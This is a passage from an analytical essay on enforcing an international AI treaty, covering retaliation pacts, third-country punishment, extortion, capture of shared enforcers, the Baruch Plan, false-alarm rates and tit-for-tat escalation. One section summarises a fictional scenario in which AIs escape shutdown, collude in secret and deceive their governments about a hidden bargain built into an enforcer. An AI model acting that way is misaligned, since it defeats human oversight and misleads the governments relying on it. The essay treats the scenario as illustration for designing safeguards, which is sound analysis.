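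The United States was also negotiating to withdraw the commitments that Antigua had accused it of breaking, according to ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*. A great power that lost a case under an AI treaty could try the same thing, and smaller members might agree because they need its participation.

### Punishment by third countries

A weak state's threat becomes stronger if other states help carry it out. *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi, 1999) shows when this helps.

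In Maggi's model, three countries are arranged in a triangle. Each runs a trade deficit with the neighbor on its right and a surplus with the neighbor on its left. Within each pair, the country with the deficit is stronger because it would lose less from a trade war, so every country is stronger than one neighbor and weaker than the other.

Maggi compares two ways to punish a country that breaks a trade agreement by raising its tariffs. In bilateral enforcement, only the victim responds, and it and the violator keep high tariffs on each other forever. In multilateral enforcement, an institution tells every country about the violation, and both of the violator's neighbors raise their tariffs against it.

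Suppose each country imports only from its right and exports only to its left. Bilateral enforcement then fails completely. The victim of a tariff buys nothing from the violator, so it has nothing to tax. With multilateral enforcement, the third country can punish the violator because it buys the violator's exports. Let G be what a country gains per period by raising its tariff, and L what it gains per period from the lower tariff on its own exports. A cheater keeps G but loses L from the next period on, so cooperation holds when

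G ≤ δL.

One might expect payments to work just as well, with each exporter paying its customer to keep tariffs low. But the exporter must be willing to go on paying, which limits the payment to δL. The customer must also value future payments enough to keep its tariff low, which limits G to δ times the payment. Together these conditions require

G ≤ δ²L.

At a discount factor of 0.9, punishment by third countries can outweigh a temptation of up to 0.9L, and payments can outweigh one of up to 0.81L. At a discount factor of 0.5, the limits are 0.5L and 0.25L. Payments do worse because they depend on two promises, and someone may break either one.

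In Maggi's model, third countries help enforce agreements when one country's strength can make up for another's weakness. They add nothing when every pair is evenly matched, because a country that expects both neighbors to punish it might as well cheat both, which doubles its gain along with its loss. Bilateral enforcement requires the weaker country in each pair to make the larger tariff cut, while the best multilateral agreement requires more of the stronger one.

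The third countries' punishment need not be severe, because making it harsher doesn't help beyond a certain point. They need to threaten it only when a strong country might cheat a weak one. If monitoring is slightly imperfect and punishing hurts outsiders slightly more than it hurts the victim, Maggi recommends the mildest outside punishment that still deters cheating. He also found that a government's power to block an investigation need not undermine enforcement, as long as the institution can tell the other members about the obstruction. Under an AI treaty, refusing to admit inspectors could therefore be a violation in itself.

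In the variable-threat example, suppose third countries promise to stop supplying A with chip-making equipment if A cheats B or walks away from a fair deal. If this raises A's loss from 2 to 6, A and B each get 5, even though B has acquired no new weapon. Countries that supply parts of the chip industry could do this for a small treaty member. It would help the United States and China less in their dealings with each other, because the gain shrinks as two rivals become more evenly matched.

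There is little evidence that third countries behave this way. Maggi acknowledged that the WTO's members had never openly punished a violator together. But he pointed to disputes in which a strong country withdrew a policy after a weaker one complained. He also noted that in 1951 the members of the WTO's predecessor agreement threatened the United States with severe joint sanctions over its dairy quotas. He thought an unspoken threat of joint punishment might explain why strong countries had not blatantly and repeatedly broken the main rules.

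The Antigua case is evidence against Maggi's argument. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* lists the case as pending, with six other WTO members as third parties, including China, Japan and the European Communities. Everybody therefore had the information that Maggi's institution would provide. But WTO rules let only the complainant retaliate, and the others had their own trade with the United States to protect. An AI treaty that relies on third countries for enforcement would have to oblige them to act, and probably compensate those that lose the most business.

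### When a threat becomes extortion

A state could use a system that punishes treaty violations to punish others when they refuse its demands. *Credible Commitments* defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if an opponent acts against one's wishes. A threat can be used to prevent an action (deterrence) or to bring one about (compellence). In extortion, a state uses compellence to obtain something it has no right to.

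In the running example, each state gets 3 per period while both comply and 1 if the treaty collapses. Suppose A programs its system to abandon the cap unless B pays it 1.5 per period. If B pays, A gets 4.5 and B gets 1.5, which is still better for B than 1. If A's government could still change its mind, B could ignore the demand, because A would also lose 2 per period by carrying out the threat. But the same commitment that stops A from forgiving cheaters also stops it from backing down to avoid that loss, so B has to take the demand seriously.

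B could commit itself first, for example by installing a system that never pays tribute. A would then gain nothing by demanding it. But if each state commits before it learns of the other's position, the treaty can collapse even though neither wanted that. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treats bargaining as something adversaries also do tacitly, each considering what expectations its actions will create. States in a retaliation pact could therefore be bargaining over tribute whenever they update their software, even if no diplomat mentions it.

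Publishing the triggers would help against the crudest demands. If A's rule stops chip deliveries when B's power use passes a declared limit, B can see that compliance will protect it. A rule that stops them when B misses a payment is plainly extortion. Extortion is harder to prevent when the rule looks honest. A could leave "suspicious activity" undefined, then tell B privately that A's analysts would think better of B's data centers if B granted a mining concession. Any member with discretion over what counts as a violation could demand favors in the same way.

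Divided enforcement makes this harder, because A needs a common finding before it may punish. A cap on penalties also limits the damage. Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, more than three times the size of its whole economy, and the arbitrators allowed less than 1% of that. The cap left Antigua with a weak threat, but the same rule would stop a powerful complainant from using a minor violation to demand a huge sum. A treaty could keep the cap and still help weak victims by letting third countries carry out the penalty.

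### Who controls the shared enforcer

If members hand punishment to a shared enforcer and actually give up their own retaliation systems, they can no longer use those systems to extort one another. Leverage then comes from control of the enforcer, and a member can gain partial control.

An exemption from enforcement would by itself give a state leverage. In the version with equal penalties, each state faces a loss of 4 and gets 5. If A can switch the enforcer off before it acts against A, A's expected loss falls to zero while B still faces 4. By Nash's formula, A then gets 7, as much as it got from its chip embargo. If A captures the enforcer, it can also direct it against B, using whatever force B has handed over. If this raises B's loss to 10, A gets the entire surplus.

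A member can gain influence in several ways. For example, a member whose engineers build most of the system has the best chance of hiding an exception that the other members' inspectors miss.

Whoever interprets the enforcer's mandate also gains leverage, because choosing how to calculate a penalty will often decide its size, without any change to the software. Antigua estimated its losses from U.S. restrictions on online gambling at $3.4 billion a year, while the United States estimated them at $500,000. An enforcer that has to calculate a penalty for an illegal training run would face similar arguments about what the run was worth.

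The enforcer also needs chips, electricity and repairs. A member that makes the chips can delay replacements, and a member that hosts the computers can cut their power. If either member cuts the enforcer's computing power by just half during a dispute, the enforcer may be unable to inspect that member's data centers when inspection matters most.

An off-switch protects members against capture of the enforcer, but it also gives leverage to any state that can use it. If 30 percent of the votes can trigger it, as in the multi-sovereign proposal, a group with that share can protect any violator and ask for something in return. Weighting votes by size could then let a great power use the switch alone. A higher threshold reduces this danger but leaves a minority with no defense if the majority captures the enforcer.

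### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about such a system in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, beginning with uranium mines. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

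Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. On December 30, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Security Council could not adopt it over Soviet opposition.

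In the variable-threat example, the weaker state gains from an impartial enforcer, but the Soviet government expected a majority friendly to Washington to control the plan's authority. The final vote was consistent with that fear. Without a veto, the majority could have ordered inspections and punishments inside the Soviet Union over Moscow's objections.

In the example, a little doubt about the enforcer is also enough to make refusal sensible. B gets 3 without the enforcer and 5 with a fair one. If a captured enforcer would leave B with nothing, B should join as long as the chance of capture is at most 40 percent. If capture would leave B with −10, the limit falls to about 13 percent. The Soviet Union could also expect its bargaining position to improve, because it was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

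Baruch had good reason to oppose the veto, because a permanent member that can block its own punishment has little to fear from the treaty. Removing the veto would have made punishment more credible to states that expected to be in the majority, and joining more dangerous for the minority. The order of disarmament raised the same difficulty, since the United States would have kept its bombs while other countries opened their mines and laboratories.

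An AI enforcer could remove some of the voting that frightened Moscow, because it would apply the agreed rules without a majority vote each time. But somebody would still vote on changes to the rules, appoint the people who maintain the system and decide whether it had malfunctioned. China might fear that America's allies would control those votes, and the United States might fear control by a coalition that wanted to limit its lead in AI. Requiring both governments to agree to any change would address both fears, but it would again let either government block repairs.

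### A hidden bargain between AIs

Governments might share every formal power over an enforcer and still lose control of it to the AIs that helped design it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional case of this.

In the story, an American AI called Agent-4 has goals that conflict with those of its makers. It escapes after the US government orders its shutdown and persuades more than a dozen countries to run copies of it. It allies with Deep-2, China's leading AI, which also has its own aims. The two gain influence over weapons in several countries. The United States relies on a third system, Elara-3, which is loyal to it.

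After an Iranian drone attack on a data center, the three AIs negotiate in secret. They agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of the resources of outer space, Agent-4 will get 25 percent, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out conflict, but they get three-quarters of the resources because Elara-3 cares more about avoiding death and destruction and is less willing to gamble. This fits the theory of variable threats, in which the side that minds a breakdown in negotiations less gets better terms.

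The AIs then design Consensus-1, a new AI that will enforce both a public arms control treaty and their private bargain. Elara-3 tells the White House about the bargain. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments they work with only about the treaty. World leaders accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, because the AIs can easily trick them, and because they see few alternatives to war. Years later, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government, which learns too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 had betrayed it.

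The scenario is not evidence that any of this would happen, because its author chose the events. He says he made the bargain hold partly because that was easier to write about than a world war. He also tried an ending in which the enforcer upheld the interests of many nations, but he ran into problems and was unsure whether they reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought the scenario was a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

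It is still a useful illustration because the people who approve Consensus-1's design depend on advisers with an interest in it. No state captures the enforcer by seizing a building or winning a vote. Giving each government its own AI adviser doesn't protect them, because the advisers have made a deal with one another. To guard against this, governments would need ways to check the enforcer that didn't depend on those advisers. They might also have to keep the design simple enough for people to understand.

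Because the White House knows of the bargain, the problem is political as well as technical. An American president who knew that an enforcer secretly favored the United States might not want to expose it. Inspectors from each member state would therefore need the right to publish their findings without their own government's permission.

### What the losers could undo

A state may accept a poor bargain more readily if it can change the terms later. The arrangements differ considerably in how far they allow this.

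| Arrangement | What a losing state could still do | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation pact | Leave, switch off its own system, build up its strength or find allies | Escaping the threats of a stronger rival |
| Divided enforcement | Refuse to carry out a finding and keep its own forces | Stopping other members from acting on the finding |
| Shared enforcer, before members hand over force | Withhold the next transfer of power | Recovering what it has already transferred |
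| Shared enforcer, after members hand over force | Use an off-switch if it has enough votes | Resisting the enforcer alone |

In a retaliation pact, Antigua would remain much weaker than the United States however often it renegotiated. It would still control its own government, and it could look for new allies or sell something the United States came to need. Divided enforcement leaves members similar freedom, because they can ignore a bad finding as easily as a good one.

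Leaving a shared enforcer is much harder once it has the members' weapons. In the scenario, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run nothing else. During that year, the treaty's members shut down about 90 percent of AI computing power and rely on inspectors. A country that later regretted joining would have to make new, unrestricted chips on a large scale while the enforcer watched for such production.

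The longer a bad bargain lasts, the more a state loses from it. Suppose the terms leave B worse off by 1 per period. At a discount factor of 0.9, B loses a total of 4.1 if it can renegotiate after five periods and 10 if it never can. B should therefore demand better terms for a permanent arrangement than for one it can leave. A state whose power is growing has a further reason to wait, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, because it expects more leverage in later talks.

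A state whose lead is shrinking has the opposite incentive, to seek a permanent agreement now. It could ask for fixed voting weights based on its present strength. Forethought, which favors fixed weights, acknowledges that they could eventually become very disproportionate. If the members wrote those weights into an enforcer's mandate and gave the enforcer their weapons, a country that had grown much stronger could correct the weights peacefully only if the countries that benefited from them agreed.

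## How errors start and spread

Even under a fair treaty, an innocent member will sometimes be punished, because monitors make mistakes. A monitor can signal a violation when nobody has cheated (a false alarm) or fail to signal a real violation (a miss). How often each mistake leads to a wrong result depends largely on how many monitors there are and how many must agree before punishment begins.

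### How often each arrangement would punish the innocent

Suppose every monitor has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month. A shared enforcer that relies on one monitor then punishes an innocent member about once every 100 months. If either of two states can start a punishment, the chance that at least one of them errs in a given month is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, which means a false punishment about every 50 months. With ten states, a false punishment happens about every 10.5 months.

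A voting rule works in the other direction. If punishment requires two of three monitors to agree, a false punishment needs two errors in the same month. The probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about once in 280 years.

| What starts a punishment | Average time between false punishments | Chance of at least one in ten years | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor | 100 months | 70% | 80% |
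| Either of two monitors | 50 months | 91% | 96% |
| Any of ten monitors | 10.5 months | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Both of two monitors | 833 years | 1% | 64% |
| Two of three monitors, independent errors | 280 years | 4% | 89.6% |
| Two of three monitors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 67 years | 14% | 89.6% |

The 96 percent in the second row applies when two states watch the same suspect. In a pact with only two members, only the victim will report a violation, so detection stays at 80 percent while false punishments still occur every 50 months. On this measure, a retaliation pact between the United States and China would do worse than a single enforcer with an equally good monitor.

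Two-of-three voting does better than the single monitor on both counts, and it detects only slightly fewer violations than letting either of two monitors act. That difference matters even less if a violation lasts for months, because the monitors get another chance to detect it each month. It matters more for a violation that is over in days, such as the theft of a model's weights.

False alarms also make a punishment weaker evidence to other states that a violation occurred. If a real violation is under way in one month out of 200, an alarm from the single monitor is right only 29 percent of the time. With ten monitors that can each act alone, that figure falls to 5 percent. Under the two-of-three rule it is 94 percent, or 78 percent if a tenth of false alarms are shared. A government that knows these odds has good reason to doubt a punishment that rests on one monitor, even if it has no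 wish to protect the accused.

### When monitors fail together

The last row of the table allows for common-cause errors, which mislead several monitors at once because the monitors share data, sensors, software or an attacker. If one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, all three monitors err together about once in 1,000 months, or 83 years. Coincidences between independent errors shorten the average interval to 67 years. If half of all false alarms have a shared cause, the average interval falls to 16 years, and if the monitors always err together, three are no better than one.

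Monitors can also miss violations for the same reason. A violator that hides its chips underground hides them from every satellite. Suppose a tenth of violations are invisible to all monitors, and each monitor still catches 80 percent overall. If either of two monitors can act alone, together they catch 89 percent of violations, instead of the 96 percent they would catch if their misses were independent.

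The history of nuclear warning systems suggests that shared faults are common. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software for testing the system had somehow put a simulated attack on the live display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter that the system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). If those three centers had voted on whether the attack was real, they could have confirmed it unanimously, because they had all received the same false warning.

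Officials caught the error because some data reached them without passing through NORAD's computer. Satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. According to Brown, officials noticed discrepancies within about a minute and dismissed the warning in less than six. However, documents later published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, indicate that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

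In June 1980 NORAD's computers raised two more false alarms. Routine messages showed "000" missiles until a fault changed some of the zeros to twos, so that they showed first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. Again the sensors had detected nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again.

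*Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) describes another false alarm on May 28 and one in October 1979, when a warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. American warning systems therefore produced at least five false alarms in just over eight months. Even though two of them probably had the same cause, a monthly error rate of 1 percent looks optimistic for a new and complicated monitoring system.

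The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on September 26, 1983. A satellite misread sunlight reflected from clouds as an American missile launch, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and kept to that view when the computer reported four more missiles. According to Physics Today, he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

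People usually, and rightly, treat Petrov's story as an argument for keeping humans in charge. A program could also have checked whether the number of missiles made sense, but only if its designers had thought to include that check. The story is equally an argument for using sensors that fail in different ways. An automated system that required both the satellite and the radar to report missiles before launching would not have fired that night, even without Petrov.

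A cap on computing power allows for checks of this kind. One fault is unlikely to distort a data center's electricity meter, its waste heat seen from orbit and the registered locations of its chips at the same time. But inspectors still have to judge what the machines are running, and if every monitor uses the same AI model for that, they will all make the same mistakes. Nuclear officers could also expect the radar to settle the matter within minutes, whereas establishing that a suspicious training run was innocent might take weeks, and an automated penalty would begin long before then.

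Independent monitors can also agree by bad luck. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American false alarms could have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been in crisis. An AI treaty would face similar coincidences, because a state is likely to move chips and use its data centers heavily when a rival is most suspicious of it.

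### False alarms that somebody causes

The calculations so far treat false alarms as accidents. An attacker can also cause them deliberately, and cyberattacks are particularly easy to blame on someone else.

In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* about a planned NSA program called MonsterMind. According to the magazine's description, quoted in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), the software would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. Programs had done that for decades, but MonsterMind would also fire back with no human involved. It is the closest reported US plan to an automated retaliation system, though the public account of it comes from Snowden.

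Snowden objected that attackers often route their attacks through computers in innocent countries. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes his example of someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital." Better tracing would only partly solve this problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* cites a congressional subcommittee's 2010 conclusion that tracing every interaction would be impractical and probably unconstitutional.

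Suppose a third state, C, forges an attack on A that seems to come from B, and A's system strikes B. B's system correctly detects an attack from A. If B's system strikes back, it makes no error, and A's system correctly detects that strike. Only the first alarm was false, but both governments now have accurate records of being attacked, and an audit of B's detector would find nothing wrong with it.

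The number of systems that can act alone matters even more against a forger than against accidents. If a forgery has a 30 percent chance of fooling any one monitor, and the monitors judge it independently, it has a 97 percent chance of fooling at least one of ten but only a 22 percent chance of fooling at least two of three. A forger who tries ten times, however, has a 91 percent chance of getting past a two-of-three vote at least once. If all three monitors read the same network logs, voting hardly helps.

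Automatic penalties are safer when they depend on evidence that is hard to fake. Making an innocent country appear to draw an extra 200 megawatts is harder than launching a cyberattack from one of its computers, although a forger might hack the meter. A treaty could let software impose trade penalties when several physical measurements indicate the same violation, and let people decide how to respond to a cyberattack after they have had time to investigate its source.

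### What a single mistake sets off

A false alarm would do limited harm if it led to only one mistaken punishment. Whether more punishments follow depends on how the accused state responds.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known rule for responding to another side's moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes it as cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's last move. It won two influential computer tournaments organized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It would be an obvious choice for a retaliation pact because rivals can easily understand it.

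Suppose A and B both use tit-for-tat and are both complying when A's system wrongly reports a violation by B. In the next period, A violates while B still complies. In the period after that, B copies A's violation, while A copies B's compliance. The two then take turns violating until another mistake interrupts the pattern (University of Helsinki lecture notes, 2011). In the running example, each state gets 5 and 0 in alternate periods, an average of 2.5.

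The next mistake either restores full compliance or leaves both states violating, with equal probability. If their systems mistake compliance for violation as often as the reverse, they spend a quarter of their time complying together, half taking turns and a quarter racing. Each state's average payoff is therefore

0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25.

Making errors rarer does not raise this long-run average, because mistakes end these cycles as well as start them. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. A well-maintained system would still go longer before its first mistake.

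Open retaliation makes the outcome worse. A state might mistake ordinary computing for a violation, but it is unlikely to mistake a rival's public withdrawal from the cap for compliance. If false alarms are the only errors, two tit-for-tat systems never both return to the cap once one has retaliated. If each system has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per period, they end up in a permanent race after about 150 periods on average.

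The usual fix is to let some apparent violations pass. Molander found that some unconditional generosity remedies the problem without letting the other side exploit the generous one. In computer simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992, a generous version of tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, did best in a noisy environment. In the running example, with 1 percent false alarms and no misses, two states that each forgive a third of apparent violations average 2.98.

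A third is also the most that a state can safely forgive with these payoffs. B gains 2 by violating once. If B then complies, A punishes it with probability 1 − q, where q is the share of violations A forgives, and B gets 0 in that period instead of 3. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

2 ≤ δ × 3 × (1 − q).

For a state that hardly discounts the future, q can be as high as one-third. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 26 percent. Forgiving a quarter still gives each state 2.97, so it brings nearly all the benefit of forgiving a third.

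Uncertainty about whether the treaty will survive would be a reason to forgive less. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024) compared strategies across many tournaments and found that a strategy should be more generous when there is noise but less generous when the game may end at any time. An AI treaty is likely to involve both noise and an uncertain end.

Another repair is to retaliate only after two defections in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes this strategy, tit-for-two-tats, as much more forgiving than tit-for-tat and still resistant to exploitation. If errors in different periods were independent, a monitor with a 1 percent error rate would raise two consecutive false alarms only about once in 10,000 periods. But errors often persist. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the Moon for missiles, and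 a second reading would have picked up the same echoes. A state can also exploit the rule by never violating twice in a row. In the running example, B could violate in every other period, average 4 and never set off a punishment.

Contrition avoids this weakness. A contrite state that broke the treaty by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. If one of A's laboratories exceeds the cap by accident, A gets 5 and B gets 0. B then violates once while A complies, which reverses the payoffs, and both return to the cap. Each has lost 1 overall. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but that contrition restored cooperation even faster against players that had, without the risk of exploitation.

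Contrition requires the state at fault to know that it was at fault. A state can realistically know this when one of its laboratories has disobeyed it, but after a false alarm the state at fault is the accuser, which believes its own monitor. B may know that it is innocent but be unable to convince A. Contrition could then work only if A had promised to let others examine its evidence, and if A's software could record that A must now let B retaliate once without responding. The US and Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry an admission of fault, though a government might prefer to take a second punishment rather than make one.

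A system could also learn to recognize when it is stuck. In a later tournament similar to Axelrod's original, tit-for-tat finished only fourteenth out of 50, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of the two best entries played tit-for-tat but also measured deadlock, and when it and its opponent were trading defections, it cooperated to break the pattern.

### Punishing a state that probably did nothing

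Forgiveness makes mistaken punishments rarer and shorter, but a treaty that relies on imperfect signals can't eliminate them. The best-known demonstration is *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), which studies a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak, so the firms fight a price war for a while whenever the price falls too far.

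If the threat of a price war is strong enough, nobody cheats. Every price war then results from weak demand, and the firms can work this out. They still have to fight, because if they excused low prices as bad luck, each firm could produce more and blame demand.

The same reasoning gives the least that false alarms must cost a treaty. Let f be the chance of a punishment in a period when everybody complies, d the chance of one after a violation, G the immediate gain from violating and K the present value of what the punishment costs a violator. Violating raises the risk of punishment by d − f, so it doesn't pay when (d − f) × K ≥ G. If an innocent state loses as much from a punishment as a guilty one, compliance costs it at least

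f × G/(d − f)

in each period on average. In the running example G is 2. With one monitor, the unavoidable loss is 0.025, so the best possible average is 2.975 instead of 3. With ten monitors that can each act alone, the loss is 0.21. Under the two-of-three rule it is less than 0.003, even when a tenth of false alarms are shared.

A government might gladly accept these small losses in principle but find them harder to accept when a particular punishment is due. After years of compliance, ministers will know that the latest alarm is probably false, and that the punishment will hurt their own exporters as well as a partner that is probably innocent. Automation would keep them from waiving the punishment, but it also means building a machine to do what its owners will usually believe is unjust.

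### How a mistake reaches bystanders

When a treaty has more than two members, a mistake about one state can damage relations among the others. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) modeled players who each deal with several partners and sometimes confuse them, treating the current partner according to what the previous one did. A state that strikes the wrong country after a forged cyberattack makes this kind of mistake.

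Reiter and colleagues placed one player who always defects among 24 who used tit-for-tat on a five-by-five grid. When players confused one partner with another half the time, defection spread from the one bad player until cooperation died out. Any rate of confusion above zero eventually had the same result. When the 24 players instead forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbors did noticeably worse.

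The spread also depended on how many partners each player had. In groups of 16 with one defector, forgiving players earned more than the defector at confusion rates of up to 85 percent when each player dealt with two neighbors in a circle. When everyone dealt with everyone, the limit was 41 percent. The major AI powers all trade with and spy on one another, so their network is closer to the second case. Too much forgiveness, however, lets the defector prosper.

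Defection can spread even when nobody confuses one partner with another. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) compares fixed pairs with a large community whose members meet a new partner in each period. Two partners' joint project succeeds with probability p if both cooperate and always fails if either defects. Members of the community can see how a new partner's earlier projects turned out, but not whose fault the failures were.

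After a failure, a member loses its good standing with some probability, and from then on others refuse to cooperate with it. When a member in good standing meets one in bad standing, it therefore defects, their project fails, and the failure goes on both records. The innocent member may then lose its standing too, although it followed the rules. By contrast, a failure in a fixed pair harms only the two partners.

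Fudenberg and Wolitzky set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g. With sufficiently patient players, the best average payoff in a fixed pair is

1 − g × (1 − p)/p.

The formula for the community is longer and always gives a lower result. The table compares the two formulas when g is 0.25. The last column applies when members can refuse to deal with a partner and the record shows this as a refusal instead of a failure.

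| Chance that an honest project fails | Fixed pair | Community | Community with recorded refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.69 |

The community also does worse as the gain from cheating grows. In the running example, a cheater gains 2 over mutual compliance, and mutual compliance is worth 2 more than a race, so g = 1. At that level, the community cannot cooperate at all if there is any noise. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings, and the stakes with dangerous technology are extremely high.

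A treaty should do better than the community in that result because its members are few and meet the same partners every year. The result also assumes that two partners never settle for mutual defection when both would do better by cooperating. Without this assumption, the community can sometimes do as well as the fixed pair. Most usefully, recording refusals stops defection from spreading to innocent partners. If A suspends chip deliveries to B as a punishment, C needs to know that A was punishing B and had not broken its own obligations.

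Divided enforcement provides such a record. In Park's model of trade disputes, a third party makes private signals of violation public, so a published finding against B would also explain A's suspension to everyone else. If the finding is wrong, only B is wrongly accused. In a ten-member retaliation pact, by contrast, A may have acted on evidence nobody else has seen, so the others have to guess whether A is an enforcer or an aggressor.

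### Many small errors or one large one

Ten separate systems make about ten times as many errors as one enforcer, but each of their errors may do less damage. Suppose a mistaken punishment cuts a member off from new chips for a month. Over 100 months, ten separate systems would make nearly ten such mistakes, each against one member. A shared enforcer would make one, but if a faulty update caused it, the enforcer could misread the data from all ten members and cut them all off at once. Members would then lose ten months of deliveries in total, about the same as with separate systems.

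A single error that disables every member's chips would still be harder to cope with than separate errors that each hit one member. Other members can lend computing time to one that loses its chips by mistake, or argue on its behalf, but nobody would have any computing time to spare if they all lost their chips together. Hospitals and power grids that depend on AI could then fail in ten countries in the same week.

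The enforcer's error could also last longer. In a pact, the other nine systems will probably contradict a false alarm, and a month may be enough to sort it out. Members of a shared enforcer may have closed down their own monitoring to save money, leaving no rival system to contradict it. If correcting its mistake took ten months instead of one, the damage would be ten times as great. Officials could expose the false alarm of 1979 because satellite and radar data reached them directly. Treaty members should keep similar direct access to sensor data, even if they give up the right to act on it.

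Divided enforcement lies between these cases. A false finding by the common body can reach every member, but it has no effect until governments act on it, and a government can decline to act if its own sensor data contradict the finding. However, governments friendly to a guilty state can also decline to act, as the sanctions on Iran showed.

A shared enforcer could reduce its own errors by containing three monitors and acting only when at least two agree. Different teams would have to build the monitors from different data, because three copies of one AI model would share most of their mistakes. Different members could each build a monitor, but a member might bias the one it builds. If one monitor always votes to convict B, a mistake by either of the others is enough to punish B falsely, and false punishments come every 50 months instead of every 280 years. If one always votes to acquit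 B, the other two must both catch a violation, and detection falls to 64 percent.

Suppose the United States builds one of three monitors, China builds another, and each monitor always favors its builder. Their votes cancel out in every case between the two countries, so the third monitor decides alone. It makes a false accusation every 100 months and misses a fifth of violations, just like an enforcer with one monitor, and the two governments still have to find somebody they both trust to build it.

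## Whether punishment stops or escalates

Punishment escalates when it grows more severe over time. Two tit-for-tat systems can trade punishments for years without escalating, because each punishment is as severe as the last. Escalation is a separate problem from false alarms, since it can follow a real violation that every monitor reported correctly.

Suppose state A punishes state B by inflicting 10 units of harm, and each state's system then retaliates with a fixed multiple of the harm it has just received.

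| | Harm done if each answers with 1.2 times | Harm done if each answers with 0.8 times |
|---|---|---|
| First punishment | 10 | 10 |
| 1st answer | 12 | 8 |
| 2nd answer | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| 5th answer | 24.9 | 3.3 |
| 10th answer | 61.9 | 1.1 |
| 20th answer | 383 | 0.1 |

At 0.8, all the harm the two states ever do to each other adds up to 50. At 1.2 there is no limit.

Each system retaliates based on its estimate of the harm it has received, and that estimate can be wrong. If both states choose a ratio of 0.8 but overestimate the harm by 50 percent, each retaliates with 1.2 times the real harm (0.8 × 1.5), and the exchange escalates as in the first column. Neither state has broken its own rule, and each will think the other is overreacting. If only one of them overestimates, the harm rises by a fifth at one step and falls by a fifth at the next, so it shrinks by 4 percent every two steps.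 The exchange still dies out, but the total harm is 550 instead of the 50 it would be if both estimates were accurate.

Errors of this size are easy to imagine. The victim of a cyberattack will count every hospital and factory that lost service, while the attacker may count only the data center it meant to hit. In the gambling dispute, Antigua estimated its losses at thousands of times the United States' figure.

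### How fast automated reactions can feed on one another

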